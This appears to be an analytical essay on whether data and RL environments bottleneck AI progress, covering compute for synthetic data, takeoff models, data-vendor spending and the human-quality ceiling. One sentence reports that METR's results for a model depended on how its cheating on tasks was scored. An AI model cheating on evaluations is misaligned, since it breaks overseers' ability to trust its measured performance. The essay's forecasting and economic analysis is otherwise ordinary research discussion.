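In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers the case where making more environments requires only more compute. He thinks it is reasonable to count that compute as training, since building environments is then a kind of self-play.

The cost depends mainly on how much the developer throws away. Take the earlier rates of about two operations per weight to write a token and six to train on it. If a model with *P* weights writes *g* tokens for each one the developer keeps, and then trains on the result,

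operations per token kept = 2*gP* + 6*P*

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations. The model then writes 16 trillion tokens of practice solutions, and the developer keeps one token in 16 and trains the model on those. Writing the solutions takes 3.2 × 10^24 operations, and training on the trillion tokens kept takes another 0.6 × 10^24. Together they add 21% to the compute used for pretraining. The 16:1 ratio is a guess from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, and the other numbers are illustrative.

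| Tokens written per token kept | Added cost, compared with the pretraining run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 16 | 21% |
| 64 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 11 times the run |

If a second model of the same size reads every token to grade the data before the developer decides what to keep, the total in the 16:1 case rises from 21% to 39%.

Chips also do less useful work per hour when they generate text than when they train models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining. For RL, which consists largely of generating text, they assume 5–20% in the article and 1–10% in the appendix. If chips are half as efficient at generating text as at training, the added cost in money is again 39%, even without grading. A developer can lower this cost by using a smaller model to write the data,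 or spread it by training several models on the same data.

The same calculation applies to RL environments. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt guesses that a model might make 100 to 1,000 attempts at a hard software task, at 10 cents to a dollar each. Training on one environment would cost between $10 and $1,000, and he thinks it could be reasonable to spend a similar amount on making it. If an AI used $100 of compute to build an environment that took $100 to train on, that stage of training would cost twice as much as it would without the building cost.

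Generating data barely changes a forecast if its share of compute stays constant, even if that share is large. Greenblatt expects training compute to grow about 3.5-fold a year. If a company always uses 20% of its compute to generate data, growth at that rate makes up for the 20% in about two months. Generating data slows growth only while its share of compute is rising, which could happen if tasks get harder and graders accept fewer attempts. In the example above, keeping one token in 64 instead of one in 16 raises the added compute from 21% to 74%.

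Environments that people build by hand do not fit into this calculation. Greenblatt regards code that helps AI systems generate environments as similar to other algorithmic research, but he regards a large project to build environments by hand as different. Such a project does not multiply the value of training compute, and its results cannot be reduced to a few ideas or a small amount of code. A company can keep accumulating them by spending more money, much as it accumulates chips.

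A forecaster could still convert experts' wages into compute at market prices, but the exchange rate would keep changing. Greenblatt estimates that operations per dollar grow about 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, a dollar buys about 4.5 times as many operations after five years, so an hour of expert work at an unchanged wage converts to 4.5 times as much compute. If experts are scarce, their wages also rise, and the forecaster again needs to know how many experts there are.

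### How much compute goes into data

The 20% share comes from the *Compute Forecast* that supports the AI 2027 scenario. The *Compute Forecast* calls its section on how companies use compute "a best guess not an informed forecast". It assumes that data generation took 20% of a leading company's compute in 2024 and would still take 20% in 2026, then 22–27% in 2027.

AI 2027 also suggests how OpenAI might have used this compute in 2024. In this scenario, a very large model writes 5 trillion tokens, all of which the company keeps. GPT-4o writes another 500 trillion, of which about 30 trillion survive search and grading. AI 2027 estimates that making this data takes 2.5 × 10^26 operations, about 2.5 times the roughly 10^26 needed to train GPT-4o on the resulting 35 trillion tokens.

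Those operations are a tenth of the company's forecast total of 2.5 × 10^27 for the year, although they occupy a fifth of its chips. The difference would make sense if the chips ran at about half their usual efficiency while generating text. "20% of compute" can therefore mean a fifth of the chips or a fifth of the operations, which are quite different amounts.

Published accounts show how much compute companies use for research and development (R&D), but not how much of it goes into data. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Press reports on investor documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which brings the research cost to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. The documents dated from September 2024,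 so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the released models. For GPT-4.5 it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Denain and Wu later made similar estimates for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
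|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. Without its Hailuo models, whose training compute Epoch had to guess, the share would be 12.2%, with a plausible range of 6.4% to 23.5%.

The rest of the money paid for experiments, models that the companies never released, and data generation. None of the three companies has published a breakdown. OpenAI also spent about $1.8 billion on serving its products in 2024, so 20% of all its compute would be around $1.4 billion, almost three times the cost of its final runs. Shares of 5%, 20% and 50% would all fit within the $4.5 billion of R&D compute that did not go to final runs.

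Newer figures also don't show how much compute goes to generating data. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which estimates that at least 66% of it went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The filing does not break down R&D compute by use. If data generation took 20% of total compute, Anthropic spent about $1.8 billion on it in those six months.

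### Where the models put data

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, was an early attempt to calculate the speed of takeoff. Its Full Takeoff Model starts from

effective compute in the largest run = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson lists among the limitations of his takeoff framework that it has "software and compute as inputs to AI development, but not data/environments". He assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had two to five years to experiment and design the training run. The experts would have to find whatever data they needed in that time, at no separate cost.

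GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, includes data in software. Its documentation describes software research as "developing better AI algorithms and using higher quality data". Epoch combines the two because it measures both by the compute they save. Software efficiency *S* grows at the rate

growth rate of *S* = *θ* × *S*^(−*φ*) × *I*^*λ*

where *I* is investment in software research, *φ* measures how much harder further gains become, *λ* measures how much researchers get in one another's way, and *θ* fits the formula to current growth. A further term slows growth as *S* approaches an upper limit.

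In this formula, more money always buys faster progress until that limit. GATE treats human labour as scarce in the wider economy, where people still have to do the tasks that machines can't, but a shortage of experts cannot directly hold back software research. The formula also has no term for depreciation, so gains in software efficiency last forever, whereas chips in GATE break down and need replacing. That is reasonable for better algorithms, but practice tasks lose their value once they become too easy for models. Greenblatt likewise expects advances in generating data to carry over less well than other algorithmic advances to models several years later.

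Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 analysis of a software intelligence explosion draws on the history of software progress. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, the historical returns are too low for progress to accelerate unless AI also contributes to the research. The analysis counts data as part of software progress. In his Forethought article, Davidson says that such forecasts, including his own, extrapolate measured efficiency gains. He explains that they leave out the amount of data because software progress means getting the same capabilities "from less compute and less data", so a forecast based on it does not require a growing supply.

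AI 2027 counts data generation as a use of compute, as the worked example does. It forecasts that data generation will grow "in tandem with post-training workloads" (fine-tuning and RL). It models the speed of takeoff with a multiplier on the pace of research, which is 4 when AI first codes better than any person, 50 when AI becomes a superhuman researcher, and 2,000 at superintelligence. The multiplier has no separate component for data, so a data shortage would have to appear as a lower multiplier.

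The group behind AI 2027 released a newer model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's model and GATE turn research inputs into software efficiency, then multiply that efficiency by training compute. The new model keeps much of that structure. It calculates research effort by multiplying "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments, by the number of experiments the company can run. More research effort raises software efficiency, which becomes harder to improve as it increases. The equations have no separate term for data, so a gain from better data can only count as software progress.

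All five models can give sensible forecasts while data keeps improving at its usual pace, but none of them directly shows what happens if it doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues' graph, however, represents data separately, so it can show an acceleration that stops because of data shortages.

### Counting the same gain twice

Suppose a developer uses 10^25 operations for a final training run and another 10^25 to generate data for it. The new model is as good as one trained with 3 × 10^25 operations on the old data. One forecaster counts only the final run and records a threefold gain in software efficiency. Another counts both and records twice as much compute and a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. Both arrive at 3 × 10^25 operations of effective compute.

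A forecaster who combines the larger compute figure with the larger efficiency gain counts the generated data twice and gets 6 × 10^25.

The first forecaster's method gives the right total but can mislead her about a software intelligence explosion. In what she calls a threefold gain, a factor of 2, or two-thirds of the growth, came from extra compute rather than better ideas. The developer cannot keep doubling the compute it uses to generate data when the stock of chips barely grows.

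GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so a forecaster who looked only at the final runs would credit all of GPT-5's improvement to software. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### Is algorithmic progress mostly better data?

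The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should separate data from algorithms. He points out that Qwen3 performs far better than the much older Llama 2, even though their architecture and training are nearly the same. He attributes almost all of the difference to larger datasets that match the skills developers care about. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

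Millidge says that he is relying on experience and that his case is "theoretically just vibes". He proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small version of this test. It combines a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and scores the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations per run, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

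These two gains overlap: multiplied together, they would be equivalent to 44 times the compute, but changing both at once was equivalent to only about 15 times, or 1.57-fold a year. The exact split therefore depends on the measure. If each gain is weighted by its growth rate, data accounts for about two-thirds.

The runs were also around 30 million times smaller than the pretraining run that AI 2027 attributes to OpenAI in 2024. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, so careful data selection may help them more than it helps large ones. Many changes to model design also help only at large scale, often by preventing training from failing. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that such scale-dependent changes account for most of the efficiency gains in pretraining over the past decade. Data's share of the gains at the frontier could therefore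 be well below two-thirds.

### What each view implies for forecasts

Suppose the two-thirds share holds at the frontier and software efficiency triples every year. Better data would then contribute about a 2.1-fold gain a year, and better algorithms about 1.4-fold. If data stopped improving, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take around six years instead of two.

Takeoff would slow down too. In his 2023 report, Davidson thinks effective compute must grow 10,000-fold to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. In a simple calculation that leaves out AI's help with research, effective compute grows about 3.2-fold a year, so this takes eight years. He estimates that software improvements alone double effective compute every year. Without two-thirds of that software growth, effective compute would only double each year in total, and the same 10,000-fold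 increase would take about 13 years.

Millidge similarly thinks that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, but that the easy gains from data will slow. His timelines have also become somewhat longer, because he takes current models' need for so many expert demonstrations and hand-built environments as a sign that they lack something essential about learning.

Davidson's reply is about the quantity of data. Researchers need to run more and more experiments, but they can use the same dataset in each one. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the data, a company can also use it to get more out of the data it already has.

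This argument is convincing for algorithms that learn more from each example, but less so when the measured gain came from the dataset itself. Choosing the best tenth of the web also lets a developer reach the same score with fewer tokens, but the next improvement requires text better than that tenth. Davidson accepts this point about quality, which is why he expects a slowdown once AI surpasses human experts.

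Davidson considers scale-dependent algorithms a greater threat to an intelligence explosion. If holding training compute constant halved the pace of algorithmic progress, the estimated return on research would also halve, which could very plausibly prevent acceleration. He classes this as a compute bottleneck because it would arise no matter how much data a company had.

Automation could also speed up progress in data. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Greenblatt observed that many past improvements in datasets are ones that automated researchers could find by experiment. These researchers could train small models on different selections of text and keep the selection that works best. A forecast would then depend little on whether past gains came from data or algorithms, because AI could produce more of both.

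That reply covers better selection of existing data but not new data. Most of the datasets in the experiment were different selections from the same finite crawl of the web, and the experiment did not test synthetic data or data from human experts. For extrapolation, whether researchers can find a gain by running experiments or need something from outside therefore matters more than how the gain is labeled.

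### Are better environments already part of the trend?

In 2025, some people expected AI progress to jump once companies replaced their poor RL environments with good ones. Greenblatt argues in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that this is unlikely, because the trend already includes gains from better environments. He thinks these gains drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend consists of many such advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and progress would have slowed without them.

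Greenblatt argues that the overall pace of progress would change little even if companies have only just started to take environments seriously, because the people and money would have come from other projects that were nearly as useful. Companies shift their priorities all the time, and the trend already reflects that. He counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend, the success of deep learning at scale and possibly large-scale pretraining. That rate suggests roughly a 10% chance of such a break in any year.

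He estimates that training compute grows 3.5-fold a year and that algorithms contribute another 4.5-fold, so effective compute grows about 16-fold a year. At that rate, a sudden fourfold gain from better environments equals half a year of progress. If environments normally contribute a doubling each year, only the remaining doubling is above trend, which puts AI three months ahead of schedule. A company's staff would notice such a gain, but it would have to be larger to show up clearly in a chart of capabilities over several years.

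DeepSeek's account of V4.1-Flash supports Greenblatt's premise that environments matter a great deal, but it does not show whether the gains were above trend. His argument gives no reason to think data can't become a bottleneck. If the trend has depended on better environments, it will continue only if they keep improving or something else takes their place.

The argument is weakest where AI might change the rate of improvement rather than add a one-time gain. Past trends cover little or no time when AI built most of the environments, so they can't show what would happen then. Greenblatt agrees that progress could accelerate if AI systems make their own environments, by the same mechanism as automated research. But he expects the effect to grow gradually, because AI will help people make mediocre environments long before it can make excellent ones alone. The pipelines described earlier fit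 that expectation, since AI does most of the building but people still supply materials and inspect the results.

Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that engineers need a few days to build a good new class of environments. An AI system would therefore need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which he expected in about three years. METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol don't show clearly how close AI systems are to that level, because the results depend heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating. They also concern tasks the model completes half the time, a lower standard than 80%.

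## What spending on data vendors shows

Most takeoff models have no separate term for data, but AI companies put a price on data whenever they buy it. If a shortage of human-made data holds back progress, companies should be willing to pay a lot for more of it. They already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data vendors, though far less than they spend on compute.

### How large the market is

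Mercor, founded in 2023, pays doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write tasks and rubrics and to grade models' answers. The Information, which saw the company's financial documents, reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% came from AI model developers. Gross revenue includes contractors' pay, which is about two-thirds of the total according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of the same report, so Mercor kept roughly $200 million.

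Vendors often quote a run rate instead, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Mercor's run rate was $2 billion in June, but doubling its half-year revenue gives only $1.2 billion, because sales were rising quickly. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that the run rate reached $3 billion by the end of October.

The evidence for other vendors varies in quality. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* gives Snorkel's own figure, while Inc. Russia relays TechCrunch's reporting on Micro1 and Handshake. The figures for Surge and Scale in Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) and *Feeding the machine* are from 2024. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Scale AI (2026) mentioned customer growth when it announced a new chief executive in July, but gave no revenue figure.

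| Vendor | Revenue | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in six months | First half of 2026 | Company documents |
| Handshake | Run rate over $1 billion | Early 2026 | Press report |
| Micro1 | Run rate of $500 million, up from $100 million eight months earlier | August 2026 | Unnamed source |
| Snorkel | Run rate over $350 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier | September 2026 | Company statement |
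| Surge | About $1.2 billion in a year | 2024 | Press interview with its founder |
| Scale | $870 million in a year | 2024 | Press report |

Chinese developers also buy from American data vendors. According to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, industry sources told Forbes that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with these vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this figure covers data services in general, not only RL environments. The known sales of individual vendors make up only a small part of this total. ChinaTalk reports that 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue came from China, or about $40 million a year at the June run rate. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, reportedly gets half of its $100 million run rate from China.

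Less is known about what each developer spends. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had talked about paying more than $1 billion for RL environments within a year, but it isn't public whether the company did so.

### What a task costs

Most of the people Barber and Denain asked about prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. The environment can add a lot to the price. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of Slack, the office messaging program, costs around $300,000. If the copy of Slack hosts 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

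Chinese prices are similar. Huxiu reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for one that covers a complete piece of work.

Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task they use in RL. Compute therefore usually costs more than the task itself, and a faulty task wastes that compute. Suppose half of all $200 tasks are faulty but only 5% of $1,000 tasks are, and the developer finds the faults only after training. Each sound task then costs $5,200, including compute, if the developer buys $200 tasks, and about $3,600 if it buys $1,000 tasks. A developer may thus pay high prices to avoid wasting compute, even if tasks are not in short supply.

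### What a small share of spending implies

Economists can estimate how much an input matters from how much companies spend on it. Suppose a company divides its training budget between data and compute to get the best result. If an extra dollar spent on data improved the result more than an extra dollar spent on compute, the company would move money to data until an extra dollar on either brought the same improvement. The benefit of 1% more of either input would then be proportional to what that 1% costs.

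Now measure the result of training on a scale where doubling both inputs doubles the output. The two elasticities then add up to 1, and

elasticity of data = spending on data / (spending on data + spending on compute)

The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reports that OpenAI expected to spend $19 billion on training in 2026. If we add the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on data, data's share of the total is 1/20, or 5%. If the elasticity of output with respect to data stays at 0.05, doubling the data multiplies output by 2^0.05, or 1.035, a gain of 3.5%. About 3.7% more compute would have the same effect. If training compute grows 3.5-fold a year, as Greenblatt expects, it grows by 3.7% in about 11 days.

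The two amounts come from different companies, and the first is only under discussion. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI has since raised its spending forecasts. An estimate for Anthropic alone is slightly higher. Tom's Hardware's analysis of Anthropic's IPO filing implies that the company spends around $12 billion a year on R&D compute. If it spent $1 billion on environments, the share would be about 8% and doubling the data would add 5.6%.

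The result depends more on which compute the calculation includes. OpenAI's $19 billion covers pretraining and experiments as well as RL. An RL task costs $200 to $2,000 and the compute to train on it costs about $2,400, so tasks make up between 8% and 45% of the combined cost. Doubling the number of tasks would then raise the output of RL training by 5% to 37%.

### Why the estimate can be wrong

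The elasticity of data may not stay at 0.05. If data and compute are hard to substitute for each other, data matters more as compute grows. A formula like the earlier one for machine and human input, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, gives data the same 5% share at the start:

output = 1 / (0.95/compute + 0.05/data)

Under the new formula, if compute grows 100-fold while data stays fixed, output grows 17-fold, and no amount of additional compute can raise the total increase above 20-fold. With a constant elasticity of 0.05, output would grow 79-fold. Doubling the data after the 100-fold increase in compute would add 72% to output under the new formula, compared with 3.5% under constant elasticity. Data can therefore account for a small share of spending today and still become a severe bottleneck later.

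Spending on data would probably give some warning of a bottleneck. Under the new formula, if data became four times as expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company would raise the share of its spending that goes to data from 5% to 9.5%. That share may already be rising. By Sacra's figures, Mercor's run rate went from $760 million to $2 billion in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI expected its training costs to roughly double over the year. But Mercor could have taken customers from other vendors, and developers have been moving towards kinds of training that use more of what it sells.

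The estimate also assumes that a company can buy as much as it wants at the going price. One founder told Barber and Denain that the difficulty of making more tasks of the required quality limits the startup's revenue. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item was only 1.5 to 3 yuan. The first 5% of the items were done carefully and the rest were filler. Large buyers now test each vendor's data by training with and without it, and permanently drop vendors whose data doesn't help.

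If good tasks are hard to get at any price, spending understates their value. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on all the good tasks it can find but would have paid $5 billion for them. Valuing the tasks at $5 billion, alongside $19 billion of compute, gives an elasticity of 0.21, so doubling the data would add about 16%.

Vendors' revenues also leave out work that developers do themselves. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes how Meta drafted elite engineers in a unit of 6,500 people to label data. If a third of the unit did this full-time at $300,000 each, it would cost about $650 million a year, more than Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026. People familiar with DeepSeek told Huxiu that nine in ten of its researchers work on data. The 5% also excludes the compute that companies use to generate data.

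Competition can lead companies to spend more on data than it is worth for improving their models. Exclusive rights to an environment cost four or five times as much as a non-exclusive licence, according to two founders Barber and Denain interviewed. ChinaTalk says American developers pay this premium to stop Chinese ones from buying the same product and to keep their training methods secret. Part of the money therefore buys an advantage over rivals rather than a better model, although an exclusive customer also has to cover production costs that several customers would otherwise share. Huxiu reports that vendors also sell data packages designed to raise scores on particular benchmarks. A company may feel it has to buy these packages because its competitors do, even if the data adds little real ability.

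### Three explanations for rising spending

Vendors say their sales are growing because AI still needs human experts. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. The post announced that Mercor had raised money at a valuation of $20 billion. According to Huxiu, Mercor estimates that leading developers have only 2–5% of the data they need. Vendors benefit if customers and investors see their product as the bottleneck, so these claims need support from someone who doesn't sell data.

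Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that all useful training data will include some human input for the foreseeable future, and that all of it will also need automation. He could be right even if people end up doing very little of the work, since a dataset includes some human input whether it takes one hour of an expert's time or a thousand.

A second explanation is that money is removing the constraint. Vendors have increased supply very quickly, and new ones can easily enter the market. The Information reports that a data startup can quickly reach $10 million in annualised revenue, and that these companies seem to have no lasting advantage over competitors. If organising this work were a scarce skill, Mercor could probably keep more than a third of its revenue.

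The number of experts involved also seems small. At $100 an hour, two-thirds of Mercor's $2 billion run rate would pay for about 13 million hours a year, or roughly 6,700 people working full-time. Foody says the company's network includes more than five million experts. Vendors are unlikely to run out of lawyers or programmers at this scale, though they might run out of people with rarer skills.

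Demand for expert work would be harder to meet during an intelligence explosion. If models improved ten times as fast and each generation still needed the same amount of expert work, a vendor of Mercor's size would need about 67,000 full-time experts instead of 6,700. That many experts exist, but the vendor would have to recruit them and check their work within months, and there is a limit to how much money can speed that up.

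Dwarkesh Patel thinks the purchases show that models generalise poorly. Developers pay for environments that teach an AI to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, whereas people don't need to practise using every program beforehand. Patel argues that if models could soon learn on the job as people do, this training would be pointless. If they can't, he thinks human-level AI is further off than many AI researchers expect.

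Teaching models every occupation separately would be expensive but perhaps not impossible. A team that trains models told Huxiu that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can make a model fairly good in some narrow fields. At 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, the examples would cost $1.5 million to $44 million per field. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. If each were a single field, covering them all would cost $1.2 billion to $35 billion. The lower figure is close to what Anthropic discussed spending in a year, and the higher one is almost twice OpenAI's expected training costs for 2026. The total could be higher, because many occupations contain several fields and developers would have to replace tasks that became too easy.

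Patel's argument is weaker as evidence about how soon models will learn on the job. Environments can pay for themselves within months, so a company might buy them even if it expected a much better learning method in two years. It can also make sense to train a model to use a program in advance, even if the model could learn it on the job. If a million copies would each use $10 of compute to learn the program, a $1 million environment that teaches them all at once is ten times cheaper.

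Training in an environment can also help a model use other programs. Tian and colleagues' model, for example, improved with tools that were not part of its training. A better test of Patel's view would be whether each generation of models needs fewer tasks than the last to learn an unfamiliar program.

### Signs that AI is replacing experts

If AI takes over more of the work, experts should receive a smaller share of what customers pay. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects the margin to reach 46% next year and 56% in 2030, according to 茄子. At 56%, contractors could receive at most 44% of revenue, down from a maximum of about two-thirds now.

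But the experts' share can also fall when a vendor sells the same data more than once. Suppose experts earn $600,000 for making a dataset that sells for $1 million, a share of 60%. If the vendor instead sells it to five customers for $300,000 each, the experts' share drops to 40% for the same work. According to Inc. Russia, Micro1's margins are rising because it automates more of its work, but it also earns gross margins of 80–90% on data it can sell repeatedly. Expert hours per sound new task would be a better measure.

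Foody says that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. Those salaries don't include pay for the experts, who are contractors, so the comparison doesn't show that AI does most of the work.

Falling task prices would be good evidence of automation if the tasks remained as sound and as hard for the best current models. The price of any particular task tends to fall anyway, because the task becomes too easy for newer models. ChinaTalk notes that a developer who waits long enough might as well have GPT-6 Astra build an environment for making slides instead of buying one. Average prices could also rise as AI takes over more of the work. If half of a vendor's tasks cost $200 and half cost $2,000, the average is $1,100. Once developers can generate the $200 tasks themselves, the average price of the tasks they still buy is $2,000.

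A fall in vendors' revenue would also be ambiguous, since developers might have moved the work to their own staff. Barber and Denain heard that developers were already doing more in-house, partly to avoid vendors' margins and keep their priorities secret. OpenAI once forecast that it would spend less on training data than the $500 million it expected to pay that year, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. That forecast doesn't show whether AI or employees would do the work instead.

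It would be stronger evidence if developers generated more data with their own models, and some of this already happens. Huxiu reports that a developer that buys 100,000 items may turn them into 300,000 by varying their form. The vendor then can't sell it more of the same and has to find new material, for example by moving to another branch of law. Here AI has replaced people in producing more examples of a known kind, but the developer still pays people for the first examples in each new area.

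## Data better than the best humans can supply

When developers pay people for the first examples in a new area, they rely on experts who can already do the work. Once AI systems do AI research better than any person, developers can't buy demonstrations from people that improve on what the systems already do. In his September 2026 article for Forethought, Davidson expects this to slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

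### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson's human-quality ceiling is the best data that a developer can easily get from human experts or from things those experts have built. A recording of a leading researcher designing an experiment is at about this level, and so is an RL environment in which a model has to reproduce a complex program that experts wrote. A good undergraduate's demonstrations fall below it. Davidson admits the concept is very vague, partly because it depends on how much work still counts as "easy".

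His argument starts from how data has improved so far. Filtering removes material far below the level of the best human work, and rewriting produces more material close to that level. Developers also increasingly pay for data that reaches it. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as demonstrations. In all these cases, the developer only had to extract skill that already existed in someone's head or in a finished product.

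Humans can't supply data better than their best work, so AI has to construct it. A banker can demonstrate a good financial model in ordinary working time. To beat the best demonstrations in its training data, an AI has to think for much longer than usual, as in iterated distillation and amplification, and this uses scarce compute. Copying existing programs also can't teach a model to write better ones than any that exist, so AI has to invent tasks that can.

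Davidson thinks this is harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Human experts already build environments around tasks that they can check but can't do. When a model succeeds at one of these tasks, its attempt is better than any demonstration a person could have given.

The last premise is the constant slowdown described earlier. Once a company's AI is above the ceiling, human data can't help improve it further, so Davidson expects the lack of such data to slow each further improvement by about the same amount.

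### The paradigm tax

Davidson calls a separate problem the "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the Transformer, the network design behind most large language models, because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI systems invent a replacement, they won't have as much material about it to learn from. They could match human researchers on methods they learned from people but fall behind on methods they invented themselves.

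Models need far more data than people do to learn. Davidson estimates that a language model trains on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. He expects AI to match human researchers through speed, numbers and breadth of knowledge before it can learn from as few examples as they do. A person can learn a lot about a new method from one good paper, but a model may need thousands of texts that use the method in different settings. It may also need new practice environments, because it would learn old ways of working from the old ones.

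AI systems could write those texts themselves. Ten million documents of 1,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens. By the operation counts given earlier, a model with a trillion weights would use about 8 × 10^22 operations to write them and train on them, which is less than 0.1% of a training run of 10^26 operations. Finding out what to write is harder. People who wrote about the Transformer could draw on years of experiments, failures and bug fixes. AI systems would have to gain similar experience of the new method while the stock of chips barely grew.

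A company can avoid the tax by keeping to familiar methods, but it then gives up the benefits of new ones, so progress is slower either way. Davidson's article gives two accounts of how long the tax lasts. In its summary, the tax returns with every new paradigm, because each arrives without a body of writing. Later, the article says that companies can improve their learning methods until models master new ideas without human writing, after which the tax disappears.

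Davidson also credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the point that AI will eventually be much better than people at learning new paradigms. People also learn new methods slowly, and no one has years of experience with a method that has just been invented. Thousands of copies of an AI could read everything about the method and practise it in parallel.

### Testing the constant handicap

Suppose that without any data problem, successive steps of AI progress would take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. The total would never exceed 24 months, however many steps there were. The table shows how different kinds of handicap change that limit. "No limit" means that the total grows without bound as more steps are added.

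| Effect of the data problem | First four steps, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 24 months |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | 36 months |
| The handicap starts at 1.5 and grows by half at every step | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | 72 months |
| The handicap starts at 2 and doubles at every step | 24, 24, 24, 24 | No limit |
| Every step takes 3 months longer | 15, 9, 6, 4.5 | No limit |

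Davidson assumes a constant handicap, under which each step still takes half as long as the one before. If the handicap instead grew by half with each step, progress would accelerate much less, and if it doubled with each step, progress would not accelerate at all.

More generally, suppose each step would take *x* times as long as the previous one without a handicap, and the handicap grows by a factor of *h* from each step to the next. Progress accelerates only if

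*x* × *h* < 1

and the total is then the length of the first step divided by (1 − *xh*). In the example *x* is 0.5, so *h* has to stay below 2.

The weaker the original acceleration, the less the handicap has to grow to stop it. If a four-month step would be followed by a one-month step, as in Davidson's example, the handicap could almost quadruple before acceleration stopped. In the earlier calculation where *s* + *pq* was 1.1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about 93% as long as the one before, so acceleration would stop if the handicap grew by about 7% with each doubling. *x* may also be above 1 to begin with. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that allowing for compute bottlenecks cuts the return on research by a factor of about three, to below 1. Progress would then slow even if data were plentiful.

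Davidson says he would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, which in the example means more than 48 months in total. A constant handicap of 2 gives 48 months, but so does a handicap that starts at 1.33 and grows by a third at every step, so his estimate leaves room for some growth in the handicap. The estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it covers only the explosion. He thinks data bottlenecks might significantly delay the automation of AI research that has to come first, because little data demonstrates skills such as good research taste.

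### Could the handicap grow?

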